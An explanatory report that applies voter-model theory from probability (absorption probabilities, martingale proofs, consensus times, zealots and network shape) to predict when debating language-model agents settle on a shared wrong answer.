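# Can the voter model predict when language-model agents that read each other's answers agree on a wrong one?

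## The question and the two processes compared

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version that many later experiments follow. One of its examples is a puzzle about the sum of the numbers on a cube's six faces. Each face has a positive integer, each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight corner numbers add up to 1,001. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. Three copies of ChatGPT first answered separately, giving 18, 1,001 and 31. After each copy read the other two answers, all three gave 31.

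Du and colleagues found that their debating agents usually settled on a single answer, and confidently affirmed it even when it was wrong, as it sometimes was. A user who sees three matching answers will be tempted to treat them as three independent pieces of evidence, so it would help to know in advance when a group is likely to agree on a wrong answer.

The voter model, from probability theory, might predict when language-model agents will agree on a wrong answer. It describes a network whose members repeatedly copy the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour until everyone agrees. Mathematicians can calculate how likely each opinion is to win and how long agreement takes. Language models do not copy at random, so the question is which of these results still hold for them.

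### The debate protocol

Each agent first answers the question alone. The experimenter then pastes the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise simultaneously, so no agent reads an answer from the current round, and the exchange can repeat for as many rounds as the budget allows. The group's output is the majority vote over the last answers, as formalized in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025). Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. In their experiments, prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to slower agreement and better final answers.

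The procedure has hardly changed since. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran three copies of one open-weight model at a time. Before each revision, each copy received the question, its own last response and the last responses of the other two. The copies revised their first answers three times, or twelve times on a subset of 600 questions. Papers count rounds differently. For example, the three rounds in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are one independent answer and two revisions. In this report, a round of debate means one revision by every agent, not counting the first answers.

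The designer of a debate chooses whose answers each agent reads. The interaction graph represents this choice, with one node per agent and a link wherever one agent sees another's answers. In the debates above, every agent reads every other agent's answers, so the graph is complete. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives the general form, in which each agent sees the responses of the agents in its neighbourhood, which includes itself.

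### The voter model

The voter model replaces the agents' reading and reasoning with a random choice of which neighbour to copy. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2025) states the standard rule. Every node of a connected graph holds one of two opinions and has a clock that rings at random times, once per unit of time on average. A node updates its opinion only when its clock rings, by picking one of its neighbours with equal probability and adopting that neighbour's opinion.

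Consensus is the state in which all nodes hold the same opinion. It is an absorbing state, which means the process can never leave it, because no other opinion is left to copy. On a finite connected graph, the process is certain to reach consensus eventually.

Liggett (1997), in *Stochastic Models of Interacting Systems*, traces the model to two independent sources. Clifford and Sudbury published it in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict, in which a change of opinion represents one side capturing a site from the other. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, called it the voter model, the name still used today. The early theory dealt with infinite grids, where agreement is not guaranteed. When sites copy their neighbors, regions of like opinion keep growing in one or two dimensions, while in three or more both opinions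 can coexist forever. Only the finite case matters here, because a debate has a handful of agents.

Response curves help compare the voter model with language models. A response curve gives the probability that an agent gives an answer, as a function of the share of its peers who give it. For the voter model, the curve is a straight line. If 30% of a node's neighbours hold an opinion, the node adopts it with probability 30% when it updates. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, tabulates the curves for other models, including a majority rule whose curve jumps at one half.

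Copying is neutral when it does not favour any answer because of its content. Suppose two agents hold a wrong answer, one holds the right answer, and a randomly chosen agent copies one of the others at random. The wrong answer gains a supporter with probability 1/3 and loses one with probability 1/3, so its share stays the same on average. On an uneven graph, the same holds for a weighted share, in which some agents count for more than others. A systematic pull, by contrast, is an average movement toward one answer because of its content. For example, an agent responds to such a pull when it adopts 31 because the factorisation of 1,001 convinces it.

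### Where the two processes differ

| | Voter model | Standard debate |
|---|---|---|
| What an updating agent sees | One neighbour's current answer | All neighbours' last responses |
| The agent's own last answer | Plays no part | Is in the prompt |
| Timing | One agent at a time, in random order | All agents at once |
| Reasons | None | Travel with the answers |
| Answers that nobody holds | Can never appear | Can appear |

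An agent can read all its neighbours' answers and still obey the voter rule exactly, if it then adopts one of them at random. Whether it obeys the rule depends on the shape of its response curve, or how its chance of giving an answer changes with the share of its peers giving that answer. With three agents and two candidate answers, only three points on the curve can be measured, because none, half or all of an agent's peers give the answer. Memory also complicates the comparison, because the agents in *Relational Priors* keep the whole dialogue so far, whereas a voter-model node responds only to its neighbours' current answers.

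The agent's own last answer is harder to fit into the voter model. Under strict copying with simultaneous updates, the agent that held 31 in the cube puzzle would have had to switch to 18 or 1,001, so the ending that Du and colleagues observed would have been impossible. If an agent's own answer counts as one of three equally likely candidates, that ending has probability 1/27.

Experiments suggest that an agent's own answer can carry far more weight than that. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, which a voter-model node would always adopt. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, adopted it on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the experimenters hid that answer. Batra and colleagues isolated the effect of ownership by relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own without changing the text. This shifted all three of their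 models toward that response, while moving the same text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. A usable response curve therefore needs two versions, one for agents that already hold the answer and one for agents that do not.

Simultaneous updating can remove the guarantee of consensus. Two agents that disagree and copy each other at the same moment will swap answers forever, whereas if one updates first, they agree at once. Three agents who all read one another don't get stuck this way, but Starnini and colleagues caution that the two updating schemes can lead to different outcomes in a given model. To compare the schemes, they count N single updates in a group of N as one unit of time, and in that sense a round of the voter model corresponds to a round of debate.

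Some debates use neither scheme and instead have the agents speak in turn, which makes speaking order matter. In one set of runs in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the adoption rate for a misinformed agent's answer was 0–17% when that agent spoke first and 24–62% when it spoke last. A response curve that depends only on how many peers give an answer cannot reproduce this difference.

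Batra and colleagues showed agents either the bare final answers of peers who disagreed with them or those peers' reasoning with the final-answer line removed. On Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answers multiplied the odds of an agent choosing the peer's option over its own by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. But written reasoning often reveals its conclusion even without that line, so the larger figure doesn't isolate the effect of the argument itself.

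Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied group agreement and found a much smaller role for reasons. Seven models from different providers judged whether candidate programs were correct, first on their own and then after seeing one another's verdicts with short excerpts of reasoning. Every judge gave a readable verdict in every round on 291 of the 600 programs, and these were easier than average. On them, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round. In a matched comparison on a separate set of 280 programs, verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of the rise that full debate did. Both results can be true, because an argument may shift an agent's preference considerably but make little difference to the final vote if the verdicts alone would have led to the same vote.

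Arguments can also lead agents to an answer that none of them started with. This cannot happen in the voter model, where agents only copy answers already present. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, a problem about an interrupted download. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's working, ChatGPT changed its answer to 160, which is correct.

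### Three meanings of a shared error

The claim that a group of agents has locked onto a shared error can refer to how the debate ends, what happened to the initial majority, or whether the agreement lasts. Predicting each of these requires different information.

Wrong unanimity means that all agents give the same incorrect answer when the debate stops. Batra and colleagues measure the share of questions on which this happens, including those where the agents agreed on the mistake before reading each other's answers. A forecast therefore needs both the distribution of first answers, which no model of the exchange can provide, and the probability of reaching unanimity by the final round. Wrong unanimity can also become more common without the group making more errors. In Shu's panel, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the first round of debate, yet by the third round every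 wrong decision was unanimous.

A wrong initial majority can survive whether or not the agents become unanimous. If two of three agents start out wrong and two are still wrong at the end, the majority vote is wrong. Here the forecast has to start from the initial split and give the probability that the majority holds. Batra and colleagues report something close to this probability for groups that began with a 2–1 split and were unanimous after three rounds. The initial majority had won in 73–83% of those groups, depending on the model.

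Random copying gives nearly the same number, so the published range is not clear evidence that agents follow the majority. When three agents are split two to one and all update at once, the lone dissenter sees two matching answers and always switches, while each of the other two switches with probability 1/2. A split group therefore becomes unanimous with probability 1/4 in each round, always on the answer that was ahead when the round began. After three rounds, 58% of groups would be unanimous, and the initial majority would have won in 78% of those. The published range also pools right and wrong majorities, so forecasting errors would require separate figures for each.

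Lock-in occurs when agents unanimously agree on a wrong answer and keep it through further rounds of exchange. In the voter model, any wrong consensus locks in because agents can only copy one another's answers. Language-model agents can reconsider even when they all agree, so we need to measure how likely an agent is to abandon a unanimous wrong answer in a given round. Even a small probability matters. If each of three agents did so independently 1% of the time, the agreement would last twelve rounds without interruption in only about 70% of groups. Batra and colleagues found that 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous by round twelve and that few agents were still changing their answers, which suggests that departures are rare. When agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, about 36% of such groups were unanimous.

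### The two predictions

The voter model's first prediction is that, when every agent reads every other, the probability of ending in consensus on an answer (its absorption probability) equals that answer's initial share, whether or not the answer is correct. If two of three agents start with the same wrong answer, the group would agree on it two times in three if the process ran to the end.

The voter model's other prediction is the consensus time, the number of rounds until all agents agree. On a complete graph, the average consensus time grows in proportion to the number of agents. Starnini and colleagues explain that consensus is slow under neutral copying because only chance fluctuations bring the group to agreement, whereas a rule that favours the majority produces agreement quickly even in a large group.

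Three agents are too few to test this well, because random copying would make 97% of 2–1 groups unanimous within twelve rounds, much as in the experiments of Batra and colleagues. Seven agents provide a better test. Random copying has the best chance of producing unanimity from a 6–1 split, where the lone judge is sure to switch and each of the other six keeps its verdict with probability 5/6. All seven then agree after one round with probability $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%. Even if every divided panel in Shu's experiment had started 6–1, unanimity would have risen from 39.5% to only about 60%, far short of the observed 95.2%. Majority-following can explain only part of the increase, because asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any peers' answers reproduced 79.6% of the rise in Shu's matched comparison.

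## Which answer wins under random copying

On a complete graph, an answer's chance of winning equals its initial share. On other connected graphs, the same rule holds if each agent is weighted by its number of neighbours. Both results follow from the same short proof, each step of which relies on a condition that a real debate might not meet.

### The weighted share of an answer

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. For example, suppose a gambler starts with one coin and makes fair one-coin bets until they have either ten coins or none. Fair bets leave the average holding unchanged, so the average final holding is still one coin. Since the final holding is either ten or zero, the probability of reaching ten must be 1/10.

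In the voter model, the weighted share of an answer behaves like the gambler's money. Consider a connected graph with $n$ agents and $m$ links, where two linked agents can each read the other. Agent $v$ has $d(v)$ neighbours, a number known as its degree. Let $x_v$ be 1 if $v$ holds the wrong answer and 0 if it holds the right one. The degree-weighted share of the wrong answer is

$$W = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_v d(v)\,x_v .$$

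Every link has two ends, so the degrees add up to $2m$ and $W$ lies between 0 (nobody is wrong) and 1 (everybody is wrong). We can calculate the expected effect of one update in three steps.

1. The update picks agent $v$ with probability $1/n$, and $v$ then copies any given neighbour with probability $1/d(v)$. The expected change in $x_v$ is therefore the sum of $(x_w - x_v)/(n\,d(v))$ over its neighbours $w$.
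2. In $W$, agent $v$ has weight $d(v)/2m$. Multiplying by this weight cancels the $d(v)$ in the denominator, so the link between $v$ and $w$ adds $(x_w - x_v)/(2mn)$ to the expected change in $W$.
3. The same link also adds $(x_v - x_w)/(2mn)$, from the updates in which $w$ copies $v$. The two terms cancel on every link, so the expected change in $W$ is zero.

So $W$ is a martingale. The agents are certain to reach consensus, and $W$ is then 1 if they agree on the wrong answer and 0 if they agree on the right one. Its expected final value is therefore the probability of a wrong consensus. By a standard result, the optional stopping theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed bounds has the same expected value at the end of such a process as at the start. Hence

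$$P(\text{wrong consensus}) = W_{\text{initial}} = \frac{\text{total degree of the agents that start out wrong}}{2m}.$$

Cooper and Rivera (2016), in *The Linear Voting Model*, use this argument for a family of copying rules, and Berenbrink, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Incremental Voting*, state the result for the voter model in the same form. Cooper and Rivera extend the argument to any number of answers by treating all the answers except one as a single answer. In the cube puzzle, where three agents began with 18, 1,001 and 31, each answer would win with probability 1/3, so the group would settle on one of the two wrong answers with probability 2/3.

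The degree weights also hold when all agents copy at once, provided the group is certain to reach consensus. For three agents split two to one, the formula gives the majority answer a 2/3 chance of winning. The earlier figure of 78% is higher because it covers only groups that agree within three rounds. In groups that take longer, the initial majority answer wins only about half the time.

### Pulling answers and pushing them

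Suppose ten agents answer a question and one is wrong. On a complete graph, each agent has nine neighbours, so the degrees add up to 90 and the wrong answer wins with probability 9/90, or 1/10. The probability is the same on a ring, or on any other connected graph where all agents have the same number of neighbours.

In a star of ten agents, one central agent exchanges answers with nine outer agents who cannot see one another, like a coordinator with nine subordinates. The centre has degree 9 and each outer agent has degree 1, for a total of 18. If only the centre starts with the wrong answer, that answer wins with probability 9/18, or 1/2. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, point out that this probability stays at 1/2 however many outer agents there are. The unweighted share of agents with the wrong answer isn't a martingale here, since its expected value rises from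 1/10 to 1/2.

The results above assume that the updating agent copies a neighbour's answer. In the invasion process, a randomly chosen agent instead imposes its own answer on a random neighbour. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) show in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* that each agent's weight is then inversely proportional to its degree, rather than proportional to it. The centre of the star has weight 1/9 and each of the nine outer agents has weight 1, so a wrong answer held only by the centre wins with probability (1/9)/(9 + 1/9), or 1/82.

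The first update explains most of this gap. Under pulling, the wrong centre is chosen to update one time in ten, and it then copies a correct answer. Otherwise, an outer agent copies the error. Under pushing, one of the nine outer agents speaks first nine times in ten. They are all right and can speak only to the centre, so the first update then removes the error.

Cooper and Rivera also solve a rule in which the chosen agent imposes its answer on all its neighbours, and Sood and colleagues solve one that begins by choosing a link at random. The probabilities below are calculated for the ten-agent star, with one agent initially wrong and one update at a time.

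| Rule | One update | Weight of an agent | Wrong centre wins | Wrong outer agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull (voter model) | A random agent copies a random neighbour | Its degree | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| Push (invasion process) | A random agent imposes its answer on a random neighbour | 1 / its degree | 1/82 | 9/82 |
| Link | One end of a random link copies the other | Equal | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Push to all | A random agent imposes its answer on every neighbour | Equal | 1/10 | 1/10 |

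An agent that reads its peers' answers and revises only its own is pulling. Pushing would suit a system in which one agent could overwrite another's answer. *Discordant Voting Processes on Finite Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) observes that pushing also makes little sense when all agents update at once, because two agents could push different answers onto the same agent. Agents in a debate pull, so the relevant weights are their degrees.

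With simultaneous pulling, the agents on a star may never agree. If the centre is wrong and all nine outer agents are right, the centre copies a right answer while the outer agents copy the wrong one, and the two sides swap answers forever. Cooper and colleagues state the result for simultaneous pulling only for connected graphs that are not bipartite. A star is bipartite because its agents can be split into two sets, the centre and the outer agents, with every link running between the sets.

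Position affects the overall chance of a wrong consensus only if it is related to which agents are likely to be wrong. When a single wrong agent is equally likely to be at any of the ten places, its answer wins with probability 1/10 under every rule in the table. Under pulling, for example, the average is (1/2 + 9 × 1/18)/10. But if a designer puts a stronger model at the centre of the star, that model's accuracy gets half of the total weight under pulling. If the centre is right 90% of the time and the outer agents are right 60% of the time, they would reach a right consensus with probability 75% on the star, against 63% on a complete graph.

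### Copying compared with voting

People usually ask several agents so that right answers can outvote wrong ones. The next figures are calculations for three agents that all read one another. Each agent independently gives the right answer to a two-answer question with probability 0.7.

| Agents wrong at the start | Probability | A majority vote is wrong | Copying ends in a wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
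| 0 | 34.3% | Never | Never |
| 1 | 44.1% | Never | 1 time in 3 |
| 2 | 18.9% | Always | 2 times in 3 |
| 3 | 2.7% | Always | Always |
| All cases | 100% | 21.6% | 30.0% |

A majority vote on the first answers is right 78.4% of the time, while copying to consensus is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone. Compared with the vote, copying gains 6.3 percentage points from groups in which two agents start out wrong but adopt the third's right answer, and loses 14.7 points from the more common groups in which one wrong agent converts two right ones.

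Random copying raises the share of groups that agree on a wrong answer from 2.7% to 30%, and the share that agree on the right answer from 34.3% to 70%. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before any exchange, three matching answers are right 92.7% of the time. After copying finishes, every group is unanimous, and 70% of them are right. The predicted rate of wrong agreement can be compared with how often real three-agent debates end in a shared error.

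With simultaneous copying, each round removes three quarters of the vote's remaining advantage over a single agent. The vote is right 72.1% of the time after one round and 70.1% after three. Unanimous agreement on a wrong answer builds up more slowly, reaching 16.8% after three rounds and 29.0% after twelve. Real debates are short, but they could still lose nearly all the benefit of voting while many groups visibly disagree.

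Adding agents would not make copying more accurate. With nine independent agents, a majority vote on the first answers is right about 90% of the time, and the chance that all nine start out wrong is about 1 in 50,000. But if the agents copy each other until they all agree, they still settle on a wrong answer 30% of the time.

The 30% doesn't depend on whether the agents make their mistakes independently. The probability of a wrong consensus equals the expected initial share of wrong answers, which is the average of the agents' error rates even if their errors are correlated. The same reasoning underlies the claim that real debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

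The vote's advantage depends on how often the agents' errors coincide. Suppose all three agents always give the same answer, as copies of one model might on some questions. They are then all right 70% of the time and all wrong 30%, both before and after copying, so voting does not improve accuracy. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, a vote is right 74.2% of the time. Before copying, all three agree on a wrong answer about 16% of the time, and copying again raises this to 30%.

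Voting can do worse than copying. If all three agents are right on 55% of questions and exactly two are wrong on the other 45%, each agent can be right 70% of the time. Copying then also succeeds 70% of the time, but the vote is right only 55% of the time. On difficult questions, voting can do worse even when the agents' errors are uncorrelated. When each agent independently has a 40% chance of being right, a vote succeeds 35.2% of the time and copying succeeds 40% of the time.

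### Agents that never change

The proof allows an updating agent to sometimes keep its answer instead of copying. *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption* (2023) covers the case in which the agent copies with a fixed probability. If that probability is the same for every agent and every answer, the degree weights don't change, but the group takes longer to agree.

The weights do change when some agents are more reluctant to copy than others. In *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks*, Moretti, Baronchelli and colleagues (2012) analyse agents that differ in how often they update and how readily they copy. In the simplest case, an agent's weight is its degree divided by its rate of copying. If the one wrong agent among ten on a complete graph copies half as often as the others, it has twice their weight, and its error wins with probability 2/11, or about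 18%, instead of 10%.

As an agent's rate of copying approaches zero, its share of the total weight approaches one. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) describes how a single agent that never changes its answer therefore brings the whole group to that answer, though this is certain only in the long run. Physicists call such agents zealots, although Starnini and colleagues note that the word first referred to agents who merely favoured one opinion. If one of ten agents never gives up a wrong answer, and the other nine start out right and update one at a time, the calculated average share of those nine holding the wrong answer is 28% after three rounds and 67% after ten.

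An agent that never changes its answer can be right, so stubbornness alone doesn't make error more likely. If one agent in a group never changes its answer, and that answer is right with probability 0.7, the group reaches the right consensus with probability 0.7, whatever the others answered first.

Two immovable agents with different answers make consensus impossible. Suppose a group has exactly two immovable agents, each independently right with probability 0.7. The group then agrees on the right answer 49% of the time, agrees on the wrong one 9% of the time, and never reaches consensus in the remaining 42% of cases. It agrees on the wrong answer much less often than the 30% under ordinary copying, because immovable agents who disagree keep both answers present in the group.

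Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) found in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* that, when such a divided group is on a complete graph, the average share of each answer settles at its share among the zealots. With three zealots for the wrong answer and one for the right one, the wrong answer has an average share of 75%, even if every other agent began with the right one. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) reports that the long-run state is independent of the other agents' first answers on arbitrary graphs as well, so initial shares would be the wrong basis for a forecast.

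When there are few zealots, the group's split can swing widely around its average. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) proves that with one zealot on each side, every possible split of the remaining agents is equally likely in the long run, whatever the group's size. In a group of ten, the eight ordinary agents would therefore all be wrong one ninth of the time, with only the zealot for the right answer dissenting. Mobilia and colleagues found that with equal numbers of zealots on both sides, the size of the swings is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of zealots, regardless of how many ordinary agents there are. A handful of zealots on each side can therefore keep even a very large group close to an even split.

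On other graphs, an agent's long-run answer depends on whom it reads. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, proved that each ordinary agent's expected opinion settles at a weighted average of its neighbours' expected opinions. If two ordinary agents sit in a line between a wrong zealot and a right one, the agent beside the wrong zealot will be wrong 2/3 of the time in the long run, and the agent beside the right zealot will be wrong 1/3 of the time.

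### The assumptions behind the proof

Random copying gives exact predictions because it assumes a great deal. Experiments with language models can test each of the following conditions separately.

1. An agent adopts an answer with a probability proportional to the share of its neighbours who give it. If agents instead sample three peers and follow the majority, an answer with a 30% share wins the sample only about 22% of the time, so its expected share falls. *Quasi-majority Functional Voting on Expander Graphs* (2020) notes that rules of this kind lie outside Cooper and Rivera's model. Designers of computer networks may prefer them for exactly this reason. *The Power of Two Choices in Distributed Voting* (2014) proposes sampling two peers, partly so that a clear initial majority almost always wins.

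2. The content of an answer has no effect on whether agents adopt or keep it. Sood and colleagues give the winning probability when this fails. Suppose that each change of answer is $r$ times as likely to go towards the wrong answer as away from it. On a complete graph of $n$ agents, of whom $k$ start out wrong, the error wins with probability $(1 - r^{-k})/(1 - r^{-n})$. With $r = 1.1$, one wrong agent in ten wins with probability 15% instead of 10%. Ten wrong agents in a hundred win with probability 61%, so a pull too weak to notice in a small debate could decide a large one.

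3. Agents only take up answers that somebody in the group already holds. ChatGPT broke this condition on the download problem, and any agent that abandons a unanimous answer breaks it as well. So does compromise. Berenbrink and colleagues study agents with numerical opinions that move one unit at a time towards a neighbour's. Starting from 18, 1,001 and 31, three such agents would end at 350 on average, a number that none of them proposed.

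4. The copying probabilities do not depend on the history of the debate. Cooper and Rivera draw each round's pattern of copying afresh from the same distribution. An agent that grows more confident each time it repeats its answer violates this condition, because its weight changes as the debate proceeds.

5. The graph stays the same, and its links run both ways. If some agents read others who don't read them, Cooper and Rivera's theorem can still apply, but the degrees are no longer the correct weights in general. The weights then have to come from the full table of who copies whom and how often.

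6. The group is certain to reach consensus. Opposed zealots violate this condition, and so does simultaneous copying on a star. Berenbrink and colleagues add that voting processes assume honest and fault-free participants, so an agent that deliberately spreads an error also falls outside the theory.

The proof holds even if the agents' random choices aren't independent. Cooper and Rivera's argument uses only the probability that each agent copies each of the others, so two agents may tend to copy the same peer in the same round without affecting which answer is likely to win. This matters for debates between copies of one model, which may well respond alike to the same answers.

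## How long random copying takes to reach agreement

Experimenters usually stop a debate after a few rounds, so to predict whether agents will all agree on a wrong answer, we need to know how quickly they reach agreement as well as each answer's chance of winning. Under random copying, the speed depends on how many agents there are, who reads whom, and whether the agents update in turn or all together. The choice of update order changes the speed by a factor of two or more.

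### Tracing answers back to their source

Under pure copying, every answer an agent gives was some agent's first answer. We can trace it to its source by finding whom the agent copied at its latest update, then whom that agent had copied at its own latest update before that, and so on back to the start. In the cube puzzle, agents A, B and C began with 18, 1,001 and 31. If B copies C and then A copies B, A's answer traces back through B to C, and B's traces back directly to C. All three agents then give 31, C's first answer.

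Each trace is a random walk backwards in time. It waits at an agent for one round on average, then jumps to one of that agent's neighbours at random. Two traces that reach the same agent at the same moment share all their earlier history, so they merge. Mathematicians call this system coalescing random walks. Aldous (2013), in *Interacting particle systems as stochastic social dynamics*, sketches the proof that it is equivalent to the voter model. The proof works by reversing a record of who copied whom.

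Once all the traces have merged, every agent's answer comes from the same source, so the agents must agree, whatever their first answers were. They can also agree earlier if all the remaining sources started with the same answer.

The traces also explain the degree weights. In the long run, a random walk on a connected graph spends time at each agent in proportion to that agent's degree. An agent with twice as many neighbours as another is therefore twice as likely to be the source of the final answer.

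On a complete graph, the merging times are easy to calculate. Suppose that $n$ agents start with $n$ different answers and that $k$ traces remain. Each trace jumps once per round on average and lands on one of the other traces with probability $(k-1)/(n-1)$, so the next merger takes $(n-1)/(k(k-1))$ rounds on average. Adding these times from $k=n$ down to $k=2$ gives

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\ \text{rounds}.$$

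Aldous's figure is twice as large because his agents update half as often. With 24 agents, agreement takes 22 rounds on average, and the last merger accounts for 11.5 of them. Most of the wait comes after the group has narrowed its answers to a few. The wait varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 12 rounds.

### Two answers on a complete graph

With only two answers, agents usually agree before all the traces have merged. Sood and colleagues find the average time to agreement by following the share of agents that hold one of the answers. Let $T(p)$ be the average number of rounds to agreement when a share $p$ of $N$ agents is wrong.

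1. One update takes $1/N$ of a round. It raises the wrong share by $1/N$ if a right agent copies a wrong one, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$. It lowers the share by $1/N$ with the same probability. (This lets an agent pick itself, which makes little difference in a large group.)
2. $T(p)$ must equal the time taken by one update plus the average remaining time after it. Rearranging gives $$p(1-p)\left[T\!\left(p+\tfrac1N\right)-2T(p)+T\!\left(p-\tfrac1N\right)\right]=-\frac1N.$$
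3. When $N$ is large, the square bracket is close to $T''(p)/N^2$, so $T''(p)=-N/(p(1-p))$. No time remains when $p$ is 0 or 1, and the only solution that meets both conditions is $$T(p)=-N\left[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

For 24 agents who start evenly divided, the formula gives $24\ln 2$, or about 17 rounds (400 single updates). Solving the equations exactly for agents who never pick themselves gives 15.5 rounds. Either figure can serve as a baseline for experiments that measure how long language-model agents take to agree.

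The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a group of 24 takes about four rounds to agree whether it starts with one wrong agent or 23. It agrees on the wrong answer 4% of the time in the first case and 96% of the time in the second, so fast agreement alone is not evidence that the answer is right.

A group that agrees quickly has most likely agreed on the answer most of its members started with, which may be wrong. Sood and colleagues derive the average time to agreement given that a particular answer wins. If only one of 24 agents starts with an error, the error takes a little over three rounds on average to die out, if it does, and about 23 to take over the whole group, if it does that instead.

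### When all agents update at once

These times assume that agents update one at a time, whereas debating agents revise together. When agents take turns, two traces merge if either one jumps to the other's position. When all agents revise at once, both traces move at the same time, so a trace that jumps to the other's old position misses it, and the two merge only if they land on the same third agent. This roughly halves the rate of merging in a large group, so 24 evenly divided agents need about 33 rounds instead of 17.

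Results for sparser graphs show the same factor of two. *Coalescing Random Walks and Voting on Connected Graphs* (Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues, 2012) cites an average of about $2n(r-1)/(r-2)$ rounds to reach agreement when $n$ agents start with $n$ different answers and update simultaneously on a random graph where each agent has $r$ neighbours. The corresponding time for agents that take turns is half as long.

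The gap between taking turns and updating together is wider in very small groups. Three agents split two to one need one round on average to agree if they take turns and four if they update together. For five agents split three to two, the exact averages are 2.3 and 6.1 rounds. The large-group formula gives 1.9 rounds for the three agents and 3.4 for the five, which is too long for agents that take turns and too short for agents that update together, as in a debate. Doubling the formula gives 3.8 and 6.7 rounds, close to the averages for updating together even though the formula assumes many agents.

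Simultaneous updating can also prevent agreement, as the endless swapping on a star shows. On any bipartite graph, each round moves every trace to the opposite side, so traces that start on different sides never meet. For example, if right and wrong answers alternate around a ring of ten agents, both neighbors of each agent hold the opposite answer, so all ten agents switch every round.

On a star, the group agrees in the first round if the centre copies an outer agent whose first answer matched the centre's, and otherwise it never agrees. If the question has two possible answers and each agent is independently right with probability 0.7, there is a 42% chance that the group never agrees.

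Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues avoid this by letting each agent keep its own answer with probability 1/2, so the agents don't always swap answers. If two agents disagree and each keeps its answer with probability $q$, they agree after the next round with probability $2q(1-q)$, because exactly one of them has to switch. Agreement takes two rounds on average with $q=1/2$, and between five and six with $q=0.9$.

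Language-model agents that can see their own last answer often keep it, so they are unlikely to swap answers endlessly in a real debate. A more plausible cause of delay is that agents rarely change their answers.

### Uneven networks

If some agents have many more neighbours than others, traces gather at the well-connected agents and meet sooner. Sood and colleagues show that the complete-graph formula still works approximately after two changes. The share $p$ becomes the degree-weighted share, and the number of agents $N$ becomes an effective number,

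$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,\frac{(\text{mean degree})^2}{\text{mean squared degree}}.$$

If two traces are placed independently, each at an agent chosen with probability proportional to its degree, they land on the same agent with probability $1/N_{\text{eff}}$.

In a network of 1,000 agents where 100 have 30 neighbours and 900 have five, the mean degree is 7.5 and the mean squared degree is 112.5. The effective number of agents is 1,000 × 7.5² / 112.5 = 500. If each answer starts with half of the weight, consensus takes about 350 rounds when agents update one at a time, compared with about 690 on a complete graph of the same size.

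Such a network reaches consensus in two stages, a short one and a much longer one. First, the wrong answer becomes roughly as common among agents with few neighbours as among agents with many, at close to its weighted share. The average gap between a group's share and the weighted share falls to 37% of its initial size after one round and to 5% after three. Then the wrong answer's share drifts slowly at random until all agents hold the same answer. In one simulation by Sood and colleagues with 200,000 agents, the first stage took less than two rounds and consensus took 1,742. If a debate on a large, uneven network behaved like this, its best-connected agents could change the group's accuracy within a few rounds, long before the group reached consensus.

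The formula treats links as random apart from the agents' degrees, and it ignores the way copying makes neighbours alike. On a sparse network, ignoring this can make the predicted time to consensus too short. ICTS's lecture slides, *The Voter Model (VM)*, cover random graphs where every agent has $r$ neighbours. On these graphs, the share of links whose two ends disagree soon falls to $(r-2)/(r-1)$ of the level in a well-mixed group. With three neighbours each, that is one half, so only half as many updates change anything and consensus takes twice as long as $N_{\text{eff}}$ implies. Randomly rewiring the links during the process speeds up consensus, according to the slides.

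On a star, the consensus time grows with the logarithm of the group's size, according to Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues, who analysed agents that keep their answers half the time. Nearly every outer agent has to update at least once, and the wait for the slowest one lengthens as the group grows. The effective number doesn't reflect this growth here either, because it stays just below four however many outer agents there are.

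### Agents that read others who do not read them

Reading often runs in one direction, as when a reviewer reads a drafter who never sees the review. With one-way links, the group may never agree. *Meeting, coalescence and consensus time on random directed graphs* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that guarantees consensus when agents take turns. The graph must contain a core whose members can all reach one another by following links from each agent to the agents it reads, and every agent outside the core must be able to reach it the same way. Tracing any agent's answer back through the agents it was copied from eventually leads into the core, so the group can only agree on an answer that started there.

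In the simplest example, a chain, ten agents are arranged in a line and each reads only the one before it. The first agent reads nobody, so it alone is the core. The group always ends up agreeing on that agent's answer, whatever the other nine answered at first. Reaching agreement takes nine rounds on average.

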